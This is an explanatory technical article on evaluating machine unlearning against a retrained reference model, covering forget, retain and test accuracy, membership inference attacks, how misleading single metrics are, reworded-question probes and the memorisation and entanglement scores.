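# Scoring Machine Unlearning Against a Reference Model: Composite Scores and the Failure of Single Metrics

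## The unlearning task and what has to be measured

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model without training a new one from scratch. A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, which training adjusts in small steps until the network's outputs fit the examples. Each example affects many weights, and later steps build on those changes, so nobody can find a photograph or a paragraph in a finished model and delete it. An unlearning method has to change the weights in some other way, and someone then has to check whether the influence is gone. In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) describe two open research problems: how to measure the influence of training data on a model, and how to measure what remains of that influence after unlearning.

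Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people ask for the deletion of their data, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, take this to cover information that a model has absorbed from training samples. They also worry that a language model may reproduce a social security number or pages of a Harry Potter novel, and that one that is good at biology may help somebody overcome an obstacle to building a biological weapon. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, add outdated data, wrong labels, and "poisoned" examples planted by an attacker. In 2023, Triantafillou and colleagues ran a competition on the privacy case for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and more than 1,100 teams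 entered. In its scenario, a company has trained a model to guess people's ages from their faces, and some of those people now want their pictures removed.

The obvious remedy is to discard the model and train another on the remaining data. The new model never sees the deleted data, but retraining is slow. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, timed it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, using a modest network, ResNet-18. Retraining took 43 minutes, while their own unlearning method took less than three. A single 43-minute retraining is tolerable, but deletion requests arrive in a stream, as *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2024) points out, and each would require another. For language models with billions or trillions of weights, Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call even partial retraining prohibitively expensive.

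Partial retraining splits the data into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each, and retrains only the sub-models whose shards contain examples to be removed. This saves nothing if those examples are spread across all the shards, and it cannot help with a model already trained in the ordinary way. Most research therefore focuses on approximate methods, which alter the existing model without guaranteeing an exact result. The NeurIPS competition allowed them roughly a fifth of the time retraining would take.

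### Sets, models and methods

Let D be the full training set. The **forget set** S is the part of D whose influence unlearning must remove, and the **retain set** R is everything else in D. The **test set** T contains examples that no model trains on.

The **original model** θₒ is trained on all of D and, left unchanged, serves as the do-nothing baseline. The **unlearned model** θᵤ is the result of applying an unlearning method to θₒ. The **retrained model** θᵣ is trained from scratch on R alone. The accuracy a(θ, X) is the share of examples in a set X that model θ gets right, so forget accuracy, retain accuracy and test accuracy are a(θ, S), a(θ, R) and a(θ, T). The accuracy gap on X is the absolute difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracies, |a(θᵤ, X) − a(θᵣ, X)|.

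That last definition makes the retrained model the **reference model**, whose behaviour counts as correct because it never saw the forget set and so behaves as a model without that data's influence would. Training twice with different random starting points gives slightly different weights, so the formal definition of unlearning compares distributions of models. When retraining isn't feasible, a substitute has to serve as the reference.

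*Fine-tuning* is one of a few methods that recur in the experiments. It continues to train the original model on the retain set alone, and relies on neural networks' tendency to forget old data while they train on other data.

*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's weights to raise the loss on the forget set. The loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. Used alone, gradient ascent is hard to stop in time. Zhang and colleagues found that language models briefly got better at forgetting, then soon lost their general ability and collapsed, producing gibberish. *Gradient difference* tries to prevent this collapse by raising the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Some papers call these two methods NegGrad and NegGrad+.

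*Random labels* gives each forget example a random label and trains the model on those labels. *SalUn*, the method of Fan and colleagues, usually does this too and adds a loss term to protect performance on the retain set. It changes only the weights to which the loss on the forget set is most sensitive, by default half of the model's weights.

*SCRUB*, from Kurmanji and colleagues, keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a "teacher" and trains a second copy, the "student". Training pulls the student's outputs towards the teacher's on the retain set and pushes them away on the forget set, in alternating rounds. *NPO*, short for negative preference optimization, is the method that Zhang and colleagues designed for language models. It lowers the probability of the forget-set text relative to the probability that the original model gave it, and the push weakens as that probability falls,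 which delays collapse. (Their formula calls the original model the "reference model", a different use of the term.)

### Four results and their targets

An unlearned model should have forgotten the forget set, kept what it learned from the retain set, and still work on new inputs. It should also carry no memorised trace of the examples that it was supposed to lose. Each of these has a simple measurement, and the retrained model supplies the value to aim for. Fan and colleagues removed a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, retrained, and averaged over ten trials:

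| Result | Plainest measurement | Value for the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Forget accuracy | 94.76% |
| Retained knowledge | Retain accuracy | 100.00% |
| Generalisation | Test accuracy | 94.26% |
| Memorisation | Share of the forget set that an attack takes for unseen | 12.88% |

The retrained model has never seen the forget set but gets almost 95% of it right, so the first row looks wrong at first. Fan and colleagues report the complement of this accuracy, 5.24%, as "unlearning accuracy".

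Suppose the forget set is a single photograph of a tabby. A model retrained without it has still trained on thousands of other cats, so it labels the photograph "cat". The original model does too, so forget accuracy should stay at 100% after unlearning. A method that made the model answer "dog" would add an error that the absence of the photograph does not explain. If the photograph instead shows a hairless cat curled up so that only its back is visible, the original model may label it correctly only because it trained on that photograph. The retrained model then gets it wrong, and the correct target is 0%.

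A random forget set contains mostly typical images. The retrained model has never seen them, and they come from the same source as the test set, so the first and third rows of the table nearly agree. Forget accuracy and test accuracy stay close when Fan and colleagues remove half of the training data, at 92.09% and 91.72%.

The target can be almost anywhere when the forget set is chosen deliberately. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, ranked training images by memorisation score, which measures how much training on an example raises a model's chance of classifying it correctly. They built three forget sets of 3,000 images each, from the bottom, middle and top of the ranking. The retrained model's forget accuracy on these sets was 99.7%, 73.6% and 23.4% for CIFAR-10, and 99.9%, 52.6% and 2.6% for CIFAR-100. *Challenging Forgets* (2024)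 searched for the forget sets that are hardest to unlearn, and the retrained model scored 100% on one of them, which contained 1% of CIFAR-10.

When unlearning removes a whole class, the right target for forget accuracy (accuracy on the removed data) is zero, because a model trained without the label "cat" does not learn to predict it. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) removed each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn. The original model had recognised between 89% and 98% of the images in the removed class, and the retrained model recognised none. Papers on this task can reasonably treat forget accuracy approaching zero as ideal, as *Synthetic Forgetting without Access* (2025) does. Using the same target does harm when the data to be forgotten are scattered examples, such as the faces of a few hundred users.

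When data is removed for privacy, over-forgetting, meaning a higher forget error than the retrained model's, is a practical problem as well as a conceptual one. Kurmanji and colleagues argue that an unusually high error on one example can itself reveal that someone had it removed, so they want the forget error to be only as high as the retrained model's. They also say that other purposes call for other targets. A developer removing harmful biases wants the model never to give the old answers, so the goal is the highest possible forget error, whatever a retrained model would do. Comparison with a retrained model tests whether a model behaves as though it had never seen the data, which is not always what people who ask for unlearning want.

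Retained knowledge has a simpler target. The retrained model was trained on the retain set and gets practically all of it right, so the target is at or near 100% in these image experiments. A method falls below it by damaging weights that the retain and forget sets share. On the middle forget set from CIFAR-100, Zhao and colleagues found that random labels cut retain accuracy to 77%. Georgiev, Park and colleagues make the same point about language models. A model trained to do badly on Harry Potter will probably lose a good deal of its English too, because most of the text in those books is ordinary English.

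Generalisation means performance on the test set. Its target is the retrained model's score, which can be lower than the original model's because the retrained model has less data to learn from. When the model must forget half of CIFAR-10, fine-tuning gives a test accuracy of 94.23%, two and a half points above the retrained model. Users would welcome the extra accuracy, but it casts doubt on the unlearning because it most likely comes from the half of the data that was supposed to have lost its influence.

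### Breadth of forgetting

Authors also use "generalisation" to mean the spread of forgetting from the listed examples to related ones, for which "breadth of forgetting" is a clearer name. Test accuracy does not measure this breadth, and the retrained model does not always have much of it.

*Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* (2026) uses training data that show the same objects as sketches, photographs, clip art and paintings, and considers a request to delete the sketches of tigers. A model retrained without those sketches still recognises tigers, even in sketches, because it has learned what a tiger looks like from the other three styles. The paper counts this as a failed deletion and proposes a method that removes tigers from the other styles too. If the retrained model is the reference, however, its behaviour is correct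 by definition and the new method over-forgets. Both judgments are defensible because they apply to different deletion requests.

Research on language models makes the same distinction. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) separate requests to forget particular passages from requests to forget everything about a person, a book or a capability. They write that the second kind is much harder because facts about one entity are connected to facts about others. In practice, researchers usually reduce it to the first kind by collecting passages about the entity and using them as the forget set. They then need a separate test of whether the model also fails on reworded questions and on questions that no passage covered.

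### Memorisation and membership inference

Accuracy measures only whether a model's answers are right. Two models can both label the same photo "cat", one with 99.9% confidence and the other with 70%, and the more confident one may have trained on that photo. Models tend to be more confident on examples they trained on than on new ones. A **membership inference attack** uses this tendency to guess whether an example was in the training data, based on the model's outputs for that example, typically the confidence or the loss.

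If an attacker has to tell forgotten examples from an equal number that the model never saw, random guessing is right half the time, so attack accuracy on a good unlearned model should be 50%. A much lower accuracy is no better, because an attacker who is nearly always wrong can reverse every guess and be nearly always right. For this reason, *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses balanced attack accuracy instead of the success rate on the forget set alone.

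The attack behind the last row of the table, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, starts by training a small classifier to tell the retain set from the test set using the model's outputs. The experimenter then runs the classifier on the forget set and counts the share of images it classifies as unseen. The retrained model scores 12.88% rather than 100%, even though it never saw any of these images, because it is confident about most ordinary pictures whether or not it trained on them, and the classifier tends to classify confident outputs as seen. So the target again depends on the forget set. In Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, it was 1% for the least memorised images and 96% for the most memorised.

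The attack and forget accuracy can also give sharply different results. When Fan and colleagues applied random labels to a tenth of CIFAR-10, forget accuracy was 92.39%, less than 2.5 points from the target. But the attack classified 37% of the same images as unseen, nearly three times the share for the retrained model.

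## Why a low score on the forgotten data does not show forgetting

Results tables in unlearning papers often put a downward arrow beside forget accuracy to show that lower is better. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) states this rule for a test of hazardous biology: "Lower accuracy implies more successful forgetting." The rule is convenient because it needs no reference model, but it rewards over-forgetting and misses knowledge that a model still reveals when someone rewords a question.

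TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, provides a small example of over-forgetting. One version has 40 forget questions, and in *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) the original model answered 23 of them exactly as in its training data. The retrained model also correctly answers the first two of these 23, which ask for an author's gender and birthplace, perhaps because both can be guessed from the author's name. The right target is therefore above zero. The same paper describes how answers change as its own unlearning method grows stronger. At first they stay fluent but often still contain the facts the model was meant to forget. Near the retrained model's level, many contain fluent inventions instead, much like the retrained model's answers. Past that level, the model mostly returns an empty answer, which gets the best possible score if lower is better.

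### Distance from the reference model

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) tested the rule on a larger scale in *Metric Unreliability in Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (titled *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* in the November version). They used three vision-language models, which answer questions about images, from the LLaVA family: LLaVA-1.5, BakLLaVA and a version built on the Qwen language model. They drew 1,000 training questions from each of two multiple-choice collections, MMBench and ScienceQA, with 100 for the forget set and 900 for the retain set. The original model is a pretrained model fine-tuned on all 1,000 questions. The reference, a retain-only model, is the same pretrained model fine-tuned by the same recipe on only the 900 retain questions.

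They then applied six methods: gradient ascent, gradient difference, random labels, fine-tuning, SalUn and NPO. They ran each one at three learning rates, 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, so a higher rate generally changes the model more. Including repeats with different random seeds, this produced 234 unlearned models across five combinations of model and question set.

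Khan and colleagues scored each one by its distance from the reference. If θ* is the retain-only model, the distance is the sum of two accuracy gaps:

D(θᵤ) = |a(θᵤ, S) − a(θ*, S)| + |a(θᵤ, R) − a(θ*, R)|

For LLaVA on MMBench, the reference model gets 81% of the forget set and 96% of the retain set right. The original model gets 99% and 95%, so its D is 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.19. An unlearned model that matched the reference on the retain set but got every forget-set question wrong would have a D of 0.81, more than four times that of the original model.

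To compare rankings of the six methods, the study uses Kendall's tau. Take every pair of methods and check whether both rankings put the same one ahead. Tau is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the number of pairs. It is +1 for identical rankings, −1 when one ranking is the other upside down, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Six methods make 15 pairs, so a tau of +0.87 means that 14 pairs agree and one does not. (A correction for ties allows values in between, such as +0.96.)

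For LLaVA at the lowest learning rate, ranking methods by forget accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by D, with a tau of +0.87 on MMBench and +0.96 on ScienceQA. At the highest rate, the order was reversed on MMBench (−1.00) and nearly reversed on ScienceQA (−0.87). Most models barely changed at the lowest rate. Their forget accuracy was still above the reference model's, so any drop brought them closer to it. At the highest rate, every method except fine-tuning pushed forget accuracy below the reference's, and retain accuracy fell too.

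Random labels had the lowest forget accuracy at every learning rate on both question sets, so it would always rank first if lower scores were treated as better. But at the highest rate it was the farthest from the reference, with a D of 1.49 out of a possible 1.77 on MMBench. The method nearest to the reference also changed with the learning rate. It was SalUn at the lowest rate (tied with random labels on ScienceQA), gradient difference at the middle rate and fine-tuning at the highest. The result of a comparison at a single learning rate therefore depends on the rate as well as the methods.

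### Healthy and collapsed models

Much of the reversal comes from collapsed models, which Khan and colleagues define as those with retain accuracy below 70%. By this definition, 64 models had collapsed and 170 were healthy. Among the collapsed models, lower forget accuracy almost always went with greater distance from the reference. The Spearman correlation, which compares ranks and also runs from −1 to +1, was between −0.88 and −0.99. Among the healthy models it was +0.47, so models with lower forget accuracy tended to be closer to the reference.

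Pooling all 234 gives −0.51, but that figure mixes the two groups and would have been different if the experimenters had tried more or fewer high learning rates. The result for the healthy group is the less certain of the two, because its size varies between settings and the 95% interval excludes zero in only two of the five. Its pooled value stayed positive, ranging from +0.37 to +0.77, when the threshold for collapse was moved between 60% and 80%.

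The rule that lower is better therefore holds roughly for an undamaged model whose forget accuracy is still above the reference model's. To know whether a model meets these conditions, an evaluator needs the reference model's forget accuracy, or at least results at several learning rates.

There is an obvious objection to all of this. D contains forget accuracy, so part of the correlation between them is arithmetic. Once LLaVA's forget accuracy on MMBench drops below 81%, each further point lost adds 0.01 to D by definition. Khan and colleagues therefore repeated the test with three targets that leave forget accuracy out:

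- the distance between the two models' activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes a question, on the forget set;
- the difference between their output probabilities on the forget set;
- how often they give the same answer to test questions that neither has trained on.

The direction held on all three measures. Lower forget accuracy went with more distant activations in every setting (correlations from −0.59 to −0.95) and with probabilities that differed more (−0.44 to −0.80, with an interval that includes zero only for Qwen). It also went with less agreement on the test questions (correlations of at least +0.91). This last result is probably the most persuasive, because it uses neither D nor the forget questions.

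In a less favourable check, they redefined D to count only the forget gap. The association then weakened for LLaVA and BakLLaVA, and its intervals included zero, so part of the original effect came from retain accuracy falling alongside forget accuracy at high learning rates. The activation result also has a weakness, because every method starts from the original model. A large edit in any direction may both lower forget accuracy and move the activations away from that model's. Among healthy models trained at the same learning rate, the association held at the middle rate but was not significant at the other two.

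Comparing the models with the do-nothing baseline avoids these correlations. Measured by D, 132 of the 170 healthy models ended up closer to the reference than the original model was, but 159 were farther away when measured by activations. None of the other 11 improved by more than 2.2%. Most of the 170 models had therefore moved towards the reference's scores and away from its internal state.

Membership inference did not measure forgetting reliably either. The study's attack score, which is higher when the attack can identify the forget set more easily, had a pooled correlation of −0.14 with D, and the sign varied between settings. In BakLLaVA on MMBench, the retain-only model scored 0.19 although it had never seen the forget set, while the original model, which had memorised it, scored 0.01. If a lower score meant more forgetting, the original model would have forgotten more than the retain-only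 model, which is the target for unlearning. Khan and colleagues limit this finding to their own attack, which uses only the model's confidence. Attacks tailored to individual examples can detect leaks that it misses.

### Checks before scoring

A low forget accuracy can also come from a faulty experiment. Khan and colleagues required three conditions to hold before interpreting any score, and they showed that each can fail without warning.

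The original model must have memorised the forget set, so the main study included only settings where its forget accuracy exceeded the retain-only model's by at least 15 percentage points and the two retain accuracies were no more than three points apart. The five settings included had forget-accuracy gaps of 18 to 21 points. The study excluded Qwen on ScienceQA, where the gap was 14 points. It also excluded MLLMU-Bench, a set of questions about people's profiles, on which the original model answered 18.9% of the forget questions correctly and the retain-only model 6.2%. That gap is less than 13 points, and with only 100 questions, sampling error is about as large as the differences between methods. The 15-point threshold is a judgment, and MLLMU-Bench would have passed at 12.

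The same condition rules out duplicates. MMBench repeats its questions with the answer options in different orders, so its 4,377 labelled rows contain only 1,175 distinct questions. If an experimenter draws 1,000 rows at random and splits them, about half of the forget questions will have a copy in the retain set. The model then trains on questions it is supposed to forget, so its accuracy on the forget set is little evidence of how well the unlearning method works.

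The scorer must also distinguish right answers from wrong ones. One lenient rule accepts an answer if the correct letter appears anywhere in it. This works tolerably well when the prompt lists the options, but some evaluation code leaves them out. Without the options, the base model scored 87% on MMBench before any fine-tuning. When Khan and colleagues marked a wrong letter as correct, the model still scored 84%. A stricter rule that looked for the text of the correct option gave 15%.

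The faulty scorer would have changed the study's conclusions. On the same properly trained models, it reduced the memorisation gap from 18 points to 4 on MMBench and from 18 to −1 on ScienceQA, as though the models had never learned the forget set. Even when the prompt included the options, the lenient rule gave one NPO model a forget accuracy of 90% instead of 67%, because the damaged model had begun to list several letters in each answer.

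Scoring free-text answers by word overlap causes a similar problem. Khan and colleagues trained models to memorise a set of biographies and compared them with a reference model that had not been trained on data about those people. When they checked whether an answer named the right person, the trained models scored 62% and the reference scored 0%. With a word-overlap score, the trained models scored 45% and the reference scored 28%, because biographies share much of their wording whoever they describe.

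Finally, the training code must work correctly. To test this, the researchers put known bugs back one at a time and measured how much more a model improved on the forget questions than on unseen ones. Correct code gave an extra gain of 31 points. Training for a single pass through the data gave 2 points, and computing the loss over the prompt and image as well as the answer gave −4. Neither bug produced an error message. With either one, an unlearned model could show a modest forget accuracy because the data was never memorised in the first place, but the test for memorisation catches both. Two other suspected bugs turned out to be harmless.

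### Reordered and reworded questions

A valid score still covers only the questions an evaluator asks. When Khan and colleagues rotated the answer options so that the correct answer had a different letter, the memorisation gap in LLaVA and BakLLaVA shrank to between 5 and 11 points. LLaVA's original model fell from 99% to 88% on the MMBench forget set, while the retain-only model's accuracy did not change. The original models had mostly memorised specific questions in a specific layout, so unlearning had little underlying knowledge to leave behind. The unlearned models answered the rearranged questions correctly about as often as the reference model did.

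To give the model memorised answers that could be recovered, they trained LLaVA again with four different orders of each question's options and held back a fifth, the reversed order. This time the memorisation gap was 14 points even on the reversed questions. They unlearned with the original order, then examined the ScienceQA forget questions that the unlearned models now got wrong. The models answered 25% of these correctly in every other order, so they had evidently retained those answers. The corresponding share for the retain-only model was 6%.

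That contrast is less solid than it looks. The retain-only model missed only 18 of the 100 forget questions, so its 6% represents just one of those 18. The experiment used one model and one random seed, and the difference on MMBench was small, at 9% against 7%. But on ScienceQA, every method exceeded the reference's rate at the two higher learning rates, which would be odd if chance were the only cause.

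Reordering options is a mild change. An earlier version of the study, which also proposed a weighted composite score, included a pilot that reworded the questions. In 24 cases where an unlearned model had failed the direct question, the pilot tried a rephrased question, an indirect one and a negated one, such as whether a wrong town was the person's birthplace. At least one of these revealed the answer in 23 cases. But the negated questions always succeeded, and a model that said "no" to everything would pass them too, so the pilot probably overstates how much knowledge remained.

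Other studies have found the same weakness with different material. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning but far fewer on equivalent questions worded differently. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated unlearning methods for models that handle both images and text, using held-out questions about real-world knowledge, and found that forgetting often did not extend beyond the training examples.

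In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) distinguished the kinds of question that can elicit a supposedly forgotten fact. They divided one topic, the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, into 25 facts. A direct question names the event and asks for the fact, such as "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the event, such as "Which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" An indirect question omits the event's name, so the model must identify the event from other details like the date. Each question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them elicits it.

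They first trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to forget the topic using direct questions only. Among the methods was *RMU*, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, which scrambles a model's internal activations on forget-set text by steering them towards a random pattern. The table gives the share of the 25 facts that each model still revealed, according to Peleg and colleagues:

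| Model | Direct questions | Direct and indirect | Reverse questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 12% | 8% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% |

Indirect questions recover most of the facts after unlearning with RMU, and reverse questions recover all of them, even though RMU looks like a near-complete success and a better method than NPO when tested only on direct questions.

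RMU also damaged knowledge it should have left intact. The original model answered 44% of a set of questions about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight, and the RMU model answered none. Its outputs broke down whenever the capitalised word "Challenger" appeared, even in a question about the word's spelling, but not when "challenger" was in lower case. The edit had apparently disrupted the model's response to the word without removing the facts. Gradient difference did far better at forgetting, but it reduced accuracy on general knowledge from 86% to 64%, and the resulting model also answered none of the shuttle questions.

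When Peleg and colleagues added reverse questions and a wider range of facts to keep to the training data, NPO's score on reverse questions fell from 92% to zero, and every method except RMU improved overall. A narrow forget set had therefore caused some of the narrow forgetting. However, the answer to a reverse question may be easy to guess, since very few shuttles have been lost. The study did not include a model retrained without the Challenger disaster, so it does not show how often a guess would succeed.

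### Text derived from the forget set

Questions about known facts are slow to write and never cover everything a model could learn from a book. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) automated the search for gaps in forgetting. They trained Llama-3 on 12 novels and fan fiction based on them, then used NPO to unlearn one of the novels, a fantasy published after the model's pretraining data ended. If unlearning was supposed to remove everything learned from that novel, a common membership inference score, computed from the least likely words in a sentence, should show the fan fiction as forgotten too. Instead, the less a fan-fiction sentence resembled the novel in the model's internal representation, the less forgotten it appeared.

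Their main experiment replaces fan fiction with generated sentences. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set.
2. Generate sentences and rephrase them repeatedly, favouring words that the fine-tuned copy finds more likely, while pushing each sentence's internal representation away from the forget set.
3. Keep a sentence only if it is fluent, if fine-tuning on the forget set clearly raised its probability, and if it lies well away from the nearest forget-set sentences.

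The second filter matters most. If training on the novel makes a new sentence more likely, the model can learn something about that sentence from the novel, even if the two share no wording.

Jia and colleagues did this for three language models and three forget sets: the novel, a collection of toxic comments and a set of texts on biological weapons. They used NPO and RMU separately to unlearn each set from each model, then applied seven common measurements to the resulting 18 models. They called a measurement inconsistent if its average on the derived sentences differed from its average on the forget set by more than half a standard deviation. This happened in 77 of 126 comparisons (61.1%), and every measurement was inconsistent for at least one model.

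Inconsistencies were more common for the novel (38 of 42 comparisons) than for the toxic comments (17) or the weapons texts (22). In 68 of the 77 inconsistent cases, the derived sentences looked less forgotten than the forget set. In the other nine, the forget set looked less forgotten, and eight of those involved the same membership score, which is based on text compression.

The 61.1% comes from a stress test and does not estimate how often measurements mislead on ordinary text. The procedure is designed to select sentences far from the forget set, and the differences shrank when Jia and colleagues relaxed that requirement. They also considered whether the unlearning methods were to blame, since a method that forgets only exact sentences would produce the same pattern. They argue that a good measurement should use the worst result across related text, which would expose such a method.

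A harder problem is that the study has no reference model, because it left out measurements that need expensive retraining. A model that had never seen the novel might also assign high probability to some of the derived sentences, because it was trained on plenty of other fantasy. The study's filter shows that the model could learn a sentence from the forget set, but not that it could learn it nowhere else. The study gives good reason to doubt that a low score on the forget set extends to related text, but it cannot establish how far forgetting should have extended.

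### Multiple choice and open answers

The format of a question matters as well as its wording. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, class it as a test of removing a capability, whereas TOFU is closer to removing particular training examples. Each WMDP question has four options, so a model that guesses at random scores 25%, and researchers commonly treat a score near that as success.

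Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared 12 methods on the biology questions using Llama-3 8B. NPO brought accuracy down to 28% and RMU to 27%, which makes them look equally good. On a question about a risk of obtaining virus particles during genome synthesis, both unlearned models chose D instead of the correct option, B, and so were scored as having forgotten. When asked to write an answer instead, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string of characters and the RMU model produced a sentence fragment unrelated to the question, which is not how a model that merely lacked some biology would behave.

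The models' internal scores for the four answer letters explain the difference between the methods. RMU keeps roughly the original range of scores but changes their order, so a different letter scores highest. NPO pushes all four scores close to zero and makes them nearly equal, while meaningless tokens get far higher scores. A multiple-choice test compares only the four letters, so its result doesn't show that the NPO model would not have chosen any of them.

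For open answers, the study uses a second model to judge whether a response implies the correct answer. Methods with the same multiple-choice accuracy could differ widely on this measure. The test format also affected how much general ability the models appeared to lose through unlearning. NPO kept about as much ability as RMU overall on general multiple-choice tests, but it did much worse on written tasks such as following instructions and solving arithmetic word problems. Even a multiple-choice test can reveal damage if it covers material outside the forget set. On MMLU, a broad academic exam, the NPO model scored 46% and the RMU model 60%. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) likewise found that gradient ascent brought two language models' WMDP accuracy close to chance but also substantially reduced their MMLU accuracy.

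Multiple choice can also make a method look worse than it is. Methods that train a model to decline questions about the forgotten topic do poorly on WMDP, where the evaluator takes the highest-scoring letter and a refusal is not among the options. Their results on open answers varied much more, and the best of these methods kept nearly all of the original model's ability on written tasks.

Even the 25% target is doubtful. WMDP provides texts to use as the forget set, on the assumption that the model learned the hazardous material from them. *SHRED* (2026) tested this assumption by searching the texts for distinctive words from each correct answer. Only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers had even one such word in the texts. The figure for biology was 92.9%, but many of those matches were coincidental. A model retrained without the texts could still have learned many of the answers elsewhere,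 so its accuracy might be well above 25%. In that case, a method that received only those texts and lowered accuracy to 25% would have removed more than the texts had taught.

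## How memorisation and overlap between datasets create the trade-off

Unlearning has two goals, forgetting the forget set and keeping everything else, and each is easy to reach alone. The unchanged original model keeps everything it should, and a model with random weights has forgotten the forget set. Reaching both goals with the same weights is hard because an adjustment that changes the model's answer to one example also changes its answers to similar ones. The severity of this trade-off depends on how much the model learned only from the forget set, and on how closely the forget set resembles the data the model should keep.

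### The memorisation score

Vitaly Feldman's memorisation score measures how much a model's answer to an example depends on having trained on it. For example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, it is:

mem(i) = P(f(xᵢ) = yᵢ when f trains on D) − P(f(xᵢ) = yᵢ when f trains on D without i)

The probabilities are shares of repeated training runs.

Suppose 97% of models trained on a clear photograph of a lorry label it correctly, as do 95% of models trained without it. The photograph's memorisation score is the difference, 0.97 − 0.95 = 0.02. Suppose also that a photograph of a frog is mislabelled "ship", and that 95% of models trained on it answer "ship", compared with 5% of models trained without it. Its score is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

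Unlearning the lorry should lower the chance of a correct answer by two percentage points, so there is almost nothing to forget. A method that forces the model to misclassify it has to alter the features the model uses to recognise lorries in general, and will probably make it get other lorries wrong. Unlearning the frog should lower the chance of the answer "ship" by 90 points. Little else in the training data supports that answer, so a precise method could remove it with little effect on other images.

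In Feldman's theory, a model trained on data with many rare types has to memorise some unusual examples to come close to the best possible accuracy on new inputs.

### The entanglement score

Zhao and colleagues call the overlap between the forget and retain sets entanglement. They measure it using embeddings, the lists of numbers that the original model's second-to-last layer produces for each image. Images that the model treats as similar have embeddings close together. If φᵢ is the embedding of image i, and μ_R, μ_S and μ are the average embeddings of the retain set, the forget set and all the training data, the entanglement score is:

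ES = [average over R of (φᵢ − μ_R)² + average over S of (φⱼ − μ_S)²] / ½[(μ_R − μ)² + (μ_S − μ)²]

The numerator measures the spread within each set in squared distances, and the denominator measures the squared distances from the two sets' centres to the overall centre. The score therefore rises as the sets become more spread out or their centres move closer together.

To build forget sets with different entanglement scores, the researchers ranked training images by distance from the overall centre. The 3,000 farthest images formed the low-entanglement set, and groups of 3,000 further down the ranking formed the medium and high sets. On CIFAR-10, the sets scored about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. The researchers repeated this on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and compared the results with those for their low-, medium- and high-memorisation forget sets.

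They tuned each unlearning method separately for each forget set. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results on the tug-of-war score. This score combines the accuracy gaps on the forget, retain and test sets into a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match with the retrained model.

| Method | Low entanglement | Medium | High | Low memorisation | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
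| Fine-tuning | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Gradient difference | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| SCRUB | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| SalUn | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Random labels | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

Every method did worse at high entanglement than at low, and most did worse as memorisation rose. SalUn and random labels, the two relabelling methods, had their best results on the most memorised images.

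The top row shows the gap between the original model and the retrained model, and the other rows show how much of it each method closed. The original model gets every forget-set image right, so its score must fall as the retrained model's forget accuracy falls. No method clearly improved on doing nothing for the least memorised images. For the most memorised, fine-tuning and SCRUB closed most of the gap, while gradient ascent closed little of it.

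Memorisation also explains part of the entanglement result. The average memorisation score of the three entanglement sets rises from 0.08 to 0.13 to 0.39, so there is also more to forget in the high-entanglement set. A high entanglement score alone doesn't make a forget set hard to unlearn. The least memorised set has an entanglement score of about 21,000, thirteen times that of the "high" entanglement set, yet doing nothing and SCRUB both score 0.99 on it. Entanglement matters when a method has to change the model's answers, or changes them unnecessarily.

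### Why relabelling damages neighbours

Zhao and colleagues suggest that entanglement harms relabelling methods most because these methods train the model on wrong labels. If a forget-set image and a retained image have nearby embeddings, training the model to mislabel the first as a ship may make it mislabel the second as well, which lowers retain accuracy.

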